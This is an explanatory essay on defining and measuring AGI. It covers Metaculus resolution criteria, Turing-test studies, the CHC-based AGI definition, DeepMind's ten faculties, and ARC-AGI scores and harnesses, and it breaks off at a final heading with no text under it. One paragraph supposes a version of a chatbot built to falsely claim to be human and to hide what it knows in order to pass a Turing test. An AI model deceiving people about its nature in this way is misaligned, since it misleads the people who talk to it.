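OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had scored 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics. That was high enough for the Metaculus question, which gives 600 as the 75th percentile in 2016. But it didn't settle whether GPT-4 had met the criterion, because OpenAI had given the model the questions largely as text and had not published its training data.

The limit on SAT papers is a sensible guard against preparation, but practice papers are all over the internet, and training data drawn from much of the internet probably includes more than nine of them. To meet the criterion, a developer would have to find and remove the papers before training, or train a special model without them. Few would do that for a school exam on which their models already do well.

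The wording of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* has changed since 2020. Early copies define "an artificial general intelligence", and the question's old web address still contains that phrase. By March 2023 the title said "weakly general AI" and the text defined only an "AI system". Copies with the old and the new wording both allow fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. The new title suggests a less general system, but a system still has to pass the same tests.

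### Twenty-four rooms

To leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, fetch a key and go back to open a door. Most of these moves earn no points, so a program that learns from its score gets almost no feedback. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) therefore treats the number of rooms reached as a good measure of ability. In its experiments, a program with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places reached 15 rooms after 50 million frames, while the same program without the bonus reached two. At 60 frames a second, 50 million frames is about 230 hours of play, more than twice what Metaculus allows.

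Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, got much further with a different method:

1. The program keeps an archive of the situations it has reached in the game.
2. It picks a promising one and restores the game to exactly that point, much as a player loads a saved game.
3. It makes random moves from there and adds any new situations to the archive.
4. After many rounds, a neural network learns to imitate the best routes, so that it can play reliably even when the game includes some randomness.

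Go-Explore scored an average of 43,763 points, almost four times the previous best. With simple information about the game, such as the room number and which keys the player holds, the average rose to 666,474. The best run passed 18 million points and completed 1,441 levels. *First return, then explore* (2020) gives the human record as 1.2 million. It also describes a bug in which the score rolled over above a million points and the software treated this as a huge loss. Nobody had noticed the bug because no program had scored enough to trigger it.

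Go-Explore easily explored 24 rooms, but it doesn't meet the Metaculus criterion. Its exploration phase used 1.2 billion frames, or about 5,600 hours of play, which is more than 50 times the limit. It also couldn't discuss the game or sit an exam. Its search depends on restoring the game to earlier states thousands of times, and work in an office or a hospital can't be restored that way. The time limit and the requirement for a unified system work well here because the search would get credit without them.

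The criterion limits the hours of play but not what a model can read beforehand. The game is from the 1980s, and people have published maps and walkthroughs. A language model that had read them might get through all 24 rooms in an afternoon, but it's unclear whether it would have learned the game in the intended sense.

### The contest behind the Turing criterion

According to *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, the committee for the first Loebner Prize contest, in 1991, realised that no program had any chance of passing the test as Turing had defined it, and changed the structure and the scoring. The judges were members of the public who had answered a newspaper advertisement. *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1997) gives the grand prize as $100,000. Hutchens had entered two programs the year before.

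By 2018 the test was much harder. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a 2023 blog post, describes finals with four judges, four programs and four people. In each of four rounds, each judge questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The post argues that this is the hardest of the Metaculus criteria because it is the only adversarial one, so a judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it.

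A contest with four judges is also a noisy measure. Suppose a program is so humanlike that each judge can only guess. If the judges decide independently, the chance that at least two of them pick the program is 11 in 16, so it would miss the silver medal about 31% of the time. A poor program with a 23% chance of fooling each judge would win the medal about 23% of the time. The Metaculus question requires a system that passes "reliably", which one contest could hardly show.

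The organisers held one more contest in 2019, without judges, and then gave up the prize. The last judged contest was already over when the "weakly general" question opened. Anthony's wording requires only a test "of the type" that would win silver, so somebody else could run one. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) depended on the prize itself. Five people made forecasts, with a median of July 2031, and Metaculus closed the question as ambiguous in March 2025. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had 791 forecasters, who put the probability at 60%. In December 2024 it was closed to new forecasts and awaiting resolution.

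### GPT-4.5 as a shy teenager

The best evidence on whether a language model can pass a Turing test comes from two studies by the same researchers. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each judge talked to either a person or a machine, and GPT-4 was judged to be human 54% of the time. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used Turing's harder format, in which the judge compares a person and a machine. The study recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each judge exchanged messages with both the person and the machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which one was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages.

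GPT-4.5 scored 73% overall, with 76% among the online workers and 69% among the undergraduates. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 56%. Both models had instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture, writes very short messages and doesn't know much about the world. Without the character, GPT-4.5 scored 36% and Llama 38%. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%, slightly more than GPT-4o without a character.

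The judges mostly made small talk and tested a witness's knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how humanlike a system is and tests intelligence only indirectly. They also doubt that simple tricks explain the whole result, because GPT-4.5 had to seem more human than a real person in the same game.

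These results don't meet the Metaculus criterion. Five minutes with a member of the public is a far easier test than 25 minutes with a judge who is trying to expose the machine. In Jones and Bergen's study, judges were most accurate when they said something strange or used a known trick for misleading chatbots, but few did either. Experienced judges in a longer contest would use these tactics more.

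The character a chatbot plays can affect whether it passes the Turing test. In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. It posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave the judges a reason to excuse its odd English and ignorance. It convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. The organisers took their 30% pass mark from Turing's paper, which predicted that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Turing offered this as a forecast of progress and did not call it a pass mark. Kocijan and colleagues describe Goostman as clearly non-intelligent, and few people now dispute that.

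Like Goostman, GPT-4.5 played a young person with little knowledge, but it had to beat a real person more than half the time. Goostman's pass mark was only 30%, and ELIZA came within seven points of that in 2025.

### A model car and a changing threshold

Metaculus has a stronger question as well, about the first "general" AI system. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened in August 2020. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a betting site, lists four criteria for a single unified system:

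- It must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which people can also send images and audio. The judges have instructions to ask difficult questions and expose the machine.
- It must be able to control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.
- It must average at least 90% on a large multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, with at least 75% in every subject.
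- It must solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with only one attempt at each.

The Turing criterion closes the main loopholes in the five-minute version. One successful demonstration is enough, as long as Metaculus considers the test well designed. The car criterion requires physical dexterity, so a system that could do every office job but had never controlled a robot would fail. Morris and colleagues don't consider physical dexterity necessary for generality.

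Some of these criteria are newer than the question. APPS and the model car that the text describes both came out in 2021, so somebody must have revised the criteria after August 2020. The knowledge criterion changed again later. The copy from 15 March 2026 in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* requires an average of 90% but no longer mentions 75% in every subject. Manifold opened in late 2021, so the change came between then and March 2026.

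The change makes the criterion easier to meet. On the 57-subject knowledge test, a model that scored 95% in 56 subjects and 60% in the last would average about 94%, so it would fail under the older rule and pass under the newer one. The older rule was closer to the idea of general competence, since a high average can hide a serious gap. But it also meant that a model could fail because of a low score in one subject, even if that score came from mistakes in the answer key.

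A forecast of 2030 under the old text answers a different question from a forecast of 2030 under the new text. On Bridgman's strict view, the two would also concern different concepts of AGI. The site's graph joins them into one line, so a reader can't tell how much of a change in the median is due to news about AI and how much to an edit.

### Still open after the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had worked out with the company's AI, Claude. Zvi (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the volunteers who maintain the proof language Lean and its mathematical library verified the proof. The conjecture was 167 years old, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Has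 the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, calls it arguably the most prestigious classical open problem in mathematics.

Metaculus listed both questions as open at some time between July and October 2026. The median forecast was 3 September 2027 for the first weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the first general one. The proof met none of the criteria that were keeping the questions open.

The weak question tests mathematics only with the SAT, a school exam. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be far better evidence of mathematical ability than a good SAT score, but the question's wording doesn't allow it as a substitute. A system that produced such a proof might even fail the SAT criterion because of what was in its training data.

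A single system also has to meet all the criteria. If four independent criteria each had an 80% chance of being met by a certain date, the chance of meeting them all would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Great progress in mathematics raises the chance of meeting only one criterion, and that chance was probably close to 100% already.

Someone also has to run the tests. The question resolves when developers demonstrate such a system or credibly state that they have one, and they have little reason to do either. Companies usually train their assistants to say that they are AI and to refuse dangerous requests, so a judge could identify one by asking how to make a chemical weapon. To pass, a company would have to make a version that falsely claims to be human and hides most of what it knows. It would also have to remove old SAT papers from the training data and have the model play a game from the 1980s.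 A company might well succeed at all of this, but the question will stay open until one tries.

Whether this counts against the question depends on what generality is. The system that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis may resemble the uneven mathematician, who does brilliant research but botches ordinary office work. If so, it isn't general by some accounts, and leaving the question unresolved may be correct. But that would be a coincidence, because the four criteria don't test office work.

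### An early result that held up

Sometimes a system passes a test much earlier than forecasters expected, and the result is significant. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model then solved about 7% of them. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. In June 2022 Google's model Minerva reached 50%, almost three years ahead of the forecast.

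Later results suggest that Minerva's score was a good sign of where AI was heading, though it was reasonable at the time to wonder whether it had merely learned the style of competition problems. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with 35 of 42 points. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best score on the much harder FrontierMath benchmark rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. The Riemann proof followed in November.

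Most experts did not expect progress to continue so fast. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. Even a week before the Riemann proof, forecasters expected it in 2035, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, notes in a passage that Zvi quotes. Todd had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and new discoveries.

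Minerva got half of the problems wrong and could not do research mathematics. Its score was a good sign for later models, which had different training and far more computing power. A definition of AGI requires more, because its test has to show what the tested system can do. The 2019 Winograd result was also followed by models with much better common sense, but it did not show what the 2019 models could do.

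When AI passes a benchmark early, other changes do not usually come equally early. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed 69 resolved questions and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. The analysis ends in June 2023, before most of the progress described here, and Prieto doubts that all these measures have much to do with AI progress. Still, the results are a reason to expect AI to pass a set of ordinary benchmarks before it has the effects that people associate with AGI.

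### Sorting the cases

A definition can pass a system that lacks the property, fail one that has it, or give no verdict. The cases fall out as follows:

| Case | Kind of failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Winograd scores in 2019 | Pass without the property | Statistical patterns replaced common sense |
| Eugene Goostman | Pass without the property | Low pass mark and a character that excused mistakes |
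| GPT-4.5 playing a teenager | Pass without the property, if the property is generality | Judges mostly tested small talk |
| GPT-4.5 without the character | Possible failure despite the property | Sounding unlike a person says little about ability |
| Go-Explore | None | The time limit and the demand for one system exclude it |
| SAT criterion | No verdict | Outsiders can't inspect the training data |
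| Loebner silver medal question | No verdict | The contest had ended |
| "Silver" Turing test question | No verdict by December 2024 | Closed and awaiting resolution |
| "Weakly general" question | No verdict, and possibly a failure despite the property | No accepted demonstration of all the criteria |
| "General" question | No verdict, and possibly a failure despite the property | Needs a robot as well as a capable model |
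| MATH | None | The forecast was wrong, but the score meant what it seemed to mean |

Most of the systems that passed without being general passed a single test. The Metaculus questions combine several tests and add conditions to prevent this, and as far as anyone can tell this has worked, since neither question has resolved positively because of a narrow system. However, many verdicts are missing because somebody has to check each extra condition, and several checks depend on people outside the forecasting site, such as contest organisers and the companies that keep their training data secret.

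The problem is worse when a forecast has no criteria. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade the last prediction in the *State of AI Report 2026*, which is just "AGI 2027". The report's makers graded their ten predictions from the previous year as two correct, five partly correct and three wrong. They said that a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them, but that rule can't help grade a prediction with no conditions.

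### What the forecasters are answering

People often quote the Metaculus medians as forecasts of AGI. Critics object that the forecasters may not be answering the question in the text. Some may read the title, think about how impressive AI has become, and give a date for their own idea of AGI. Defenders of the medians reply that regular users of the site know how far the criteria can depart from the title and forecast accordingly. If the critics are right, the medians reflect opinions on AGI and are weak evidence about the Turing tests and model cars in the criteria. If the defenders are right, it's a mistake to quote the medians as dates for AGI, because they are forecasts about the criteria.

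Some evidence suggests that people do read the criteria. On the betting market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one user bet on "no", citing Montezuma's Revenge and the demand for a unified system. The Metaculus median at the time was 18 October 2025, so the crowd seemed to be taking these requirements lightly. The Metaculus question was still open well into 2026, so the bettor's doubts about the date were justified.

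Another check is whether the forecast probabilities are consistent. A system that meets all the criteria must pass the silver Turing test, so meeting them all can't be more likely than passing that test. Forecasters gave the test a 60% chance of being passed by 2026. In one copy of the weak question, they gave a 25% chance that all the criteria would be met before 10 September 2025 and a 50% chance before 11 December 2026, which implies a chance between 25% and 50% by the start of 2026. That is below 60%, as it should be, although the copies of the two forecasts may come from different months. Forecasters who ignored the criteria could also have produced this order by chance.

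The medians have also moved in ways that don't clearly favour either side. The Decoder once reported a median of January 2026 for the weak question, about 25 years earlier than the forecast in early 2020. That date passed without a resolution. Later copies, including a June 2026 listing from Metaculus, show these medians:

| Date of the copy | First weakly general system | First general system |
|---|---|---|
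| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between October 2025 and June 2026 the median for the weak question moved eight months later, although AI was improving quickly. Forecasters who went only by how impressive AI looked would probably have moved it earlier, so some may have noticed that nobody was running the tests. But then, within a few months, the median for the stronger question moved more than two years earlier. Progress in mathematics and programming doesn't make it easier for a robot to assemble a model Ferrari, so general excitement about AI may partly explain such a large shift. News about robots could also have contributed.

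Forecasters can read the criteria carefully and still consider them a poor definition of AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the market's creator will find it absurd to call the system that settles the stronger question AGI. Very few people had placed bets, so the figure means little, but the argument behind it is better. All the tests are short, and a system could pass them without being able to run a company or carry out a project that takes months. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) complains that prediction markets and Metaculus frustrate their users by "gaming resolution criteria". Even forecasts based on a close reading of the criteria can therefore fail to tell people what they want to know about AGI.

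The choice of definition can matter more than the choice of forecasters. Lee compares the undefined "AGI 2027" with a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which gave its panel of experts and experienced forecasters a written definition. That definition requires AGI to outperform the top 10% of human experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median was 2050, about two decades later than the Metaculus medians. The panel may be more cautious, but its question was also much harder. Metaculus could separate the two explanations by asking the same users for dates for each criterion, the whole set, and AGI as they understand it.

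## Definitions that start from a theory of ability

Metaculus's "weakly general" question defines the term only by its tests, one of which requires a system to play Montezuma's Revenge. Replacing the game with a better test would therefore change the question.

Some researchers begin with a theory of what general ability consists of, derive tests from it, and replace the tests when they no longer measure that ability. Similarly, when candidates start to memorise a driving test route, examiners choose another route with junctions and traffic, and nobody thinks the meaning of "safe driver" has changed. The examiners know what the new route must include because their idea of safe driving never depended on the old one.

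One approach to defining general AI starts from a theory of ability used in intelligence testing, and another takes its theory from cognitive science more broadly. A third starts from Chollet's account of intelligence as efficient learning.

### The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, takes its list of human abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Psychologists built that theory over more than a century using factor analysis, which infers underlying abilities from the correlations between test scores.

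Suppose 1,000 people take six tests, three involving words (vocabulary, general knowledge and reading) and three involving shapes (rotating a figure, folding paper and getting through a maze). Scores on any two tests of the same kind correlate at 0.7, but scores on a word test and a shape test correlate at only 0.3. Factor analysis can explain this pattern with two hidden variables, called factors, one for each group of tests. If each test correlates at 0.84 with its group's factor, two tests in the same group will correlate at 0.84 × 0.84, or about 0.7. If the factors correlate with each other at 0.43, tests from different groups will correlate at 0.84 × 0.43 × 0.84, or about 0.3. Psychologists might call the factors verbal and spatial ability and attribute the correlation between them to *g*.

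The theory, refined through many such studies, has *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals are now based on it, explicitly or implicitly.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes how the AGI definition was derived from the theory. A list by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of the definition's 32 co-authors, has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and made ten domains from the rest. The match is not exact, because the AGI definition splits McGrew's single ability for storing and retrieving long-term memories into two domains, as some later versions of the theory do.

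### GPT-4 and GPT-5 by domain

Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The latest version of *A Definition of AGI* gives these scores:

| Domain | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
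| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding a rule, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing words, sounds or images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering last week's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising images, rotating shapes | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
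| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero for storage on requests that most people would find easy, such as describing the main conflict in a film the user showed the model last weekend. Both also scored zero out of the four retrieval points awarded for not inventing facts. One sample question is about Napoleon's key strategy in South Africa, where he never campaigned.

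There are no comparable scores for the models of 2026. The website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, used the published scores for its frontier model. Those scores are probably out of date. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, which includes working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback, and GPT-6 Astra has since done very well at games with unstated rules. In mathematics, however, GPT-5 already had full marks. A system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher, because the standard is an educated adult and ability beyond that level doesn't count.

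Hendrycks and colleagues define the tasks in words and add sample questions. They usually treat a good result on an existing dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and they expect testers to use the best tests available at the time. A tester can rephrase questions or write similar ones to catch a model that has trained on the originals. Anyone may grade a system this way, so two careful graders can reach different totals, which is tolerable for research but would be a problem for anyone who had bet on the result.

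### Averages and weak spots

A system that scored 100% in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage would average 90%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would be zero because one score is zero.

Both methods still count the same systems as AGI. No domain can score above 100%, so either mean reaches 100% only when every domain does. Below 100%, the two means can differ, which matters to people who report progress towards AGI or write a lower pass mark, such as 90%, into a contract.

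In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati puts both methods into one formula. With s₁ to s₁₀ for the domain scores, it is

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10]^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which lowers the score even more when some domains are weak. With p far below zero, only the weakest domain counts. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with 58% under an earlier version of the AGI definition, and GPT-4 scores 7%.

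The formula breaks down at zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a floor of one millionth. The result can then depend more on the floor than on the model. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16%, but a floor a thousand times smaller would halve it to 8%. With Fourati's floor, the imaginary system with nine perfect scores would get 25% instead of zero.

Small improvements in a weak domain also affect the average and the geometric mean very differently. If GPT-5's score for storage rose from 0 to 3 points out of 10, its average would rise from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean would rise from zero to 54%. A developer seeking publicity could therefore report a large gain in the geometric mean after adding a modest memory feature.

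Fourati defends the stricter methods by pointing out that human abilities depend on one another and that the weakest part often limits a complex machine. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They compare the mind to an engine, warn that a system that scored 90% overall but zero for storage would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. The ten separate scores are more useful than either mean, because a weakness like the forgetful expert's limits only the tasks that require the weak ability.

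Hendrycks and colleagues concede that weighting the abilities equally is another choice. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system scoring 90% on processing speed would gain nine points towards AGI even if it could not store new memories. Reynolds would replace the flat checklist with an account of intelligence as a cluster of abilities that sustain one another.

Modest changes to the weights hardly affect GPT-5's average, though. It would be 61% if storage and retrieval counted as one domain out of nine, as in McGrew's list, and 60% if speed didn't count at all. The method of combining the scores matters far more, since it can lower the same model's score from 57% to zero.

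*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the definition with fixing its structure in advance. Because the ten domains are already set, a company cannot quietly drop one in which its model fails. But the theory doesn't determine how to adapt the tests for machines, what weights to use or who certifies a result, so whoever makes those choices should disclose them.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

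In March 2026 Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which also divides general intelligence into ten parts. Eight are basic faculties:

- perception;
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions;
- attention;
- learning;
- memory;
- reasoning;
- metacognition, or knowing and monitoring one's own thinking;
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses.

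The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these at once.

Burnell and colleagues' list shares only a few parts with that of Hendrycks and colleagues. It has no separate faculty for mathematics, and Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks. The two teams both started from a theory of human ability, within six months of each other, and produced different lists, so that starting point alone does not determine which abilities a definition includes.

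Some of the difference comes from the evidence they used. Factor analysis finds abilities by studying how people differ. If everyone does equally well on a test, the scores can't correlate with anything, so no factor appears. A theory built this way can overlook an ability that nearly all adults share but a machine may lack. Burnell and colleagues also draw on laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients, which can reveal such abilities. For example, patients who cannot form new memories show how much ordinary life depends on being able to do so.

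The proposed evaluation has three stages:

1. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate the faculty, vary in format and difficulty, and stay private. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools.
3. For each faculty, the testers calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms. The ten percentages form its cognitive profile.

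The human sample is an improvement because it replaces the imagined educated adult with people whose scores anyone can look up. With a profile, there is also no need to combine ten numbers into one. Burnell and colleagues also want a margin of uncertainty around each result, since a model may give very different answers to the same task on different runs.

Their reading of the profiles is less convincing. They write that a system below the human median in even one faculty "shows significant cognitive weaknesses" and that lagging behind people in any faculty would show that it can't match the generality of human intelligence. But most people are below the median in something. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. If scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, the share would still be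 about 9%. A system that reached the median in every faculty would have a more even profile than most of the adults in the sample, so this standard is much stricter than it sounds.

Burnell and colleagues illustrated their method with three invented systems because they could not score real ones. Good tests were missing for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and many of the better benchmarks in other areas were public. Google therefore announced a contest, described in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, with $200,000 in prizes for tests of those four faculties and of executive functions. Nobody has yet measured how much each faculty matters for success at real work, though it is reasonable to expect that a system that can't plan will struggle with long projects.

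The two teams also disagree about aids. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a model uses one strength to hide a weakness, for example by searching the web because its memory is unreliable. It is hard to say which aids should count as contortions. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering also uses a strength in language to solve problems it couldn't solve at once, yet few people would forbid that. People also make up for unreliable memory by keeping diaries.

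Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give human participants whatever tools the AI has. They admit that this can change what a test measures. If everyone may search the web, a history quiz tests searching instead of memory. Still, the rule is easier to apply because testers don't have to decide which tools count as part of a mind.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

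The ARC-AGI benchmarks are much narrower. They target one ability, learning something new from little experience. Their makers have replaced the test twice.

Each task in ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet released in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the test taker has to apply that rule to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help. The tasks need no language or schooling, only ideas that small children have, such as that objects persist and can be inside one another. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

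The winner of a 2020 contest scored about 20% by having a computer search through combinations of operations that people had written by hand, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Language models grew much larger over the next few years, with little effect on the scores. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that most approaches stayed below 20% until 2024. Then contestants began to retrain their models briefly on the examples in each task, which raised the best contest score to 53.5%. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, also made rapid progress. This pattern is good evidence that the test measured something other than the knowledge that models gained as they grew.

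ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but required several steps or several rules at once, so a typical task took people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24%. Commercial models did better. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro improved from 31% to 54% when outside software made it check and revise its answers. The cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31.

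By then, information about the test's format had started to leak into training data. The test software sends each grid as a table of numbers and doesn't say which colour each number stands for, but a version of Gemini 3 wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is the correct code for ARC puzzles. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model was trained on a lot of ARC material, but they can't tell whether anyone intended this or how much it helped.

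Even when the test tasks are private, a developer can have a model invent and solve millions of puzzles like the public ones, check the answers by computer, and train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to explore, work out what each action does, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to win. 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately different, so that practice on the public games helps less.

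If a typical successful person needs *h* actions to complete a level and the AI needs *a* actions, the AI's score for the level is (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap slightly above 1. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

When the benchmark opened, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%. The foundation says that humans can solve all the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. A typical person might not finish them all. OpenAI later estimated from game records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

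### Astra with and without its earlier reasoning

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, was so bad at small puzzle games. Some of the low scores resulted from the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them, but not the reasoning behind them. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the model lost the oldest part too.

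OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

In September GPT-6 Astra took the test both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores on 55 private games at each setting for how long the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
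|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, Astra forgets the game after every move and has to rely on its notes. With the other harness, it remembers the game. The first score therefore seems to depend on both learning an unfamiliar game and writing useful notes, while the second depends mostly on learning.

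The scores by effort fit this reading, since more reasoning usually helps under the standard harness and hardly matters under the other. They don't prove it, because a score near 100% has no room to rise. Running many models with both harnesses would be a better test. A single ability might explain both sets of scores if the two rankings were nearly the same, but if some models ranked high on one and low on the other, the harnesses would be measuring at least partly different things. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores for each model, which will make this comparison possible.

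Both scores came from a harness, so The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, unfairly singles out the higher one. The higher score is probably better for a comparison with people. The human players had no notepad, but they didn't lose their train of thought after every move either. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, since it gives them all the same conditions. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, which Astra did not fully do.

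With its reasoning preserved and its effort at maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels. By the benchmark's own measure, it learned these games more efficiently than people do. But that measure doesn't include money. The 99.9% run cost almost $19,000, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. The measure also leaves out what a system knew beforehand, which Chollet's definition takes into account. The public games had been available for about six months when Astra came out, and outsiders can't check how much its training included games like them.

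After Astra's result, ARC Prize repeated that a top score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It called Astra a major advance but pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. This caution is sensible, because the result is strong evidence that Astra can learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar world but much weaker evidence that it could learn a trade.

### Theories of people and theories of machines

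A theory of how people's abilities differ may not apply to AI models. In people, vocabulary and general knowledge are correlated partly because reading builds both. Different abilities may be correlated in AI models. Chollet and colleagues observe that reasoning models succeed where their training covers the subject and a computer can check the answers. If that is right, a factor analysis of AI models might group tasks by how much training data exists and how easy the answers are to check. Proving a theorem and writing a program would then fall in one group and planning a wedding in another, although all three take reasoning.

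Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues are more cautious and expect some human abilities to be irrelevant to machines and some machine abilities to have no human counterpart. They ask only what a system can do, not how it does it.

These replies work if the theory is only a checklist, since a list of what people can do is a reasonable starting point for testing whether a machine can do the same. But without measurement invariance, a story-recall test that is a good guide to a person's memory may be a poor guide to a model's memory for anything except short stories. Testers of AI therefore need many more tasks for each ability, or evidence that scores on the tasks also correlate in models.

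Human abilities are also doubtful as requirements for generality. A deaf professor would lose most of the points for auditory processing and so could not reach 100% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, despite clearly having general intelligence. Having all ten abilities may well be enough to make a machine general without each of them being necessary.

### Replacing the tests and keeping the target

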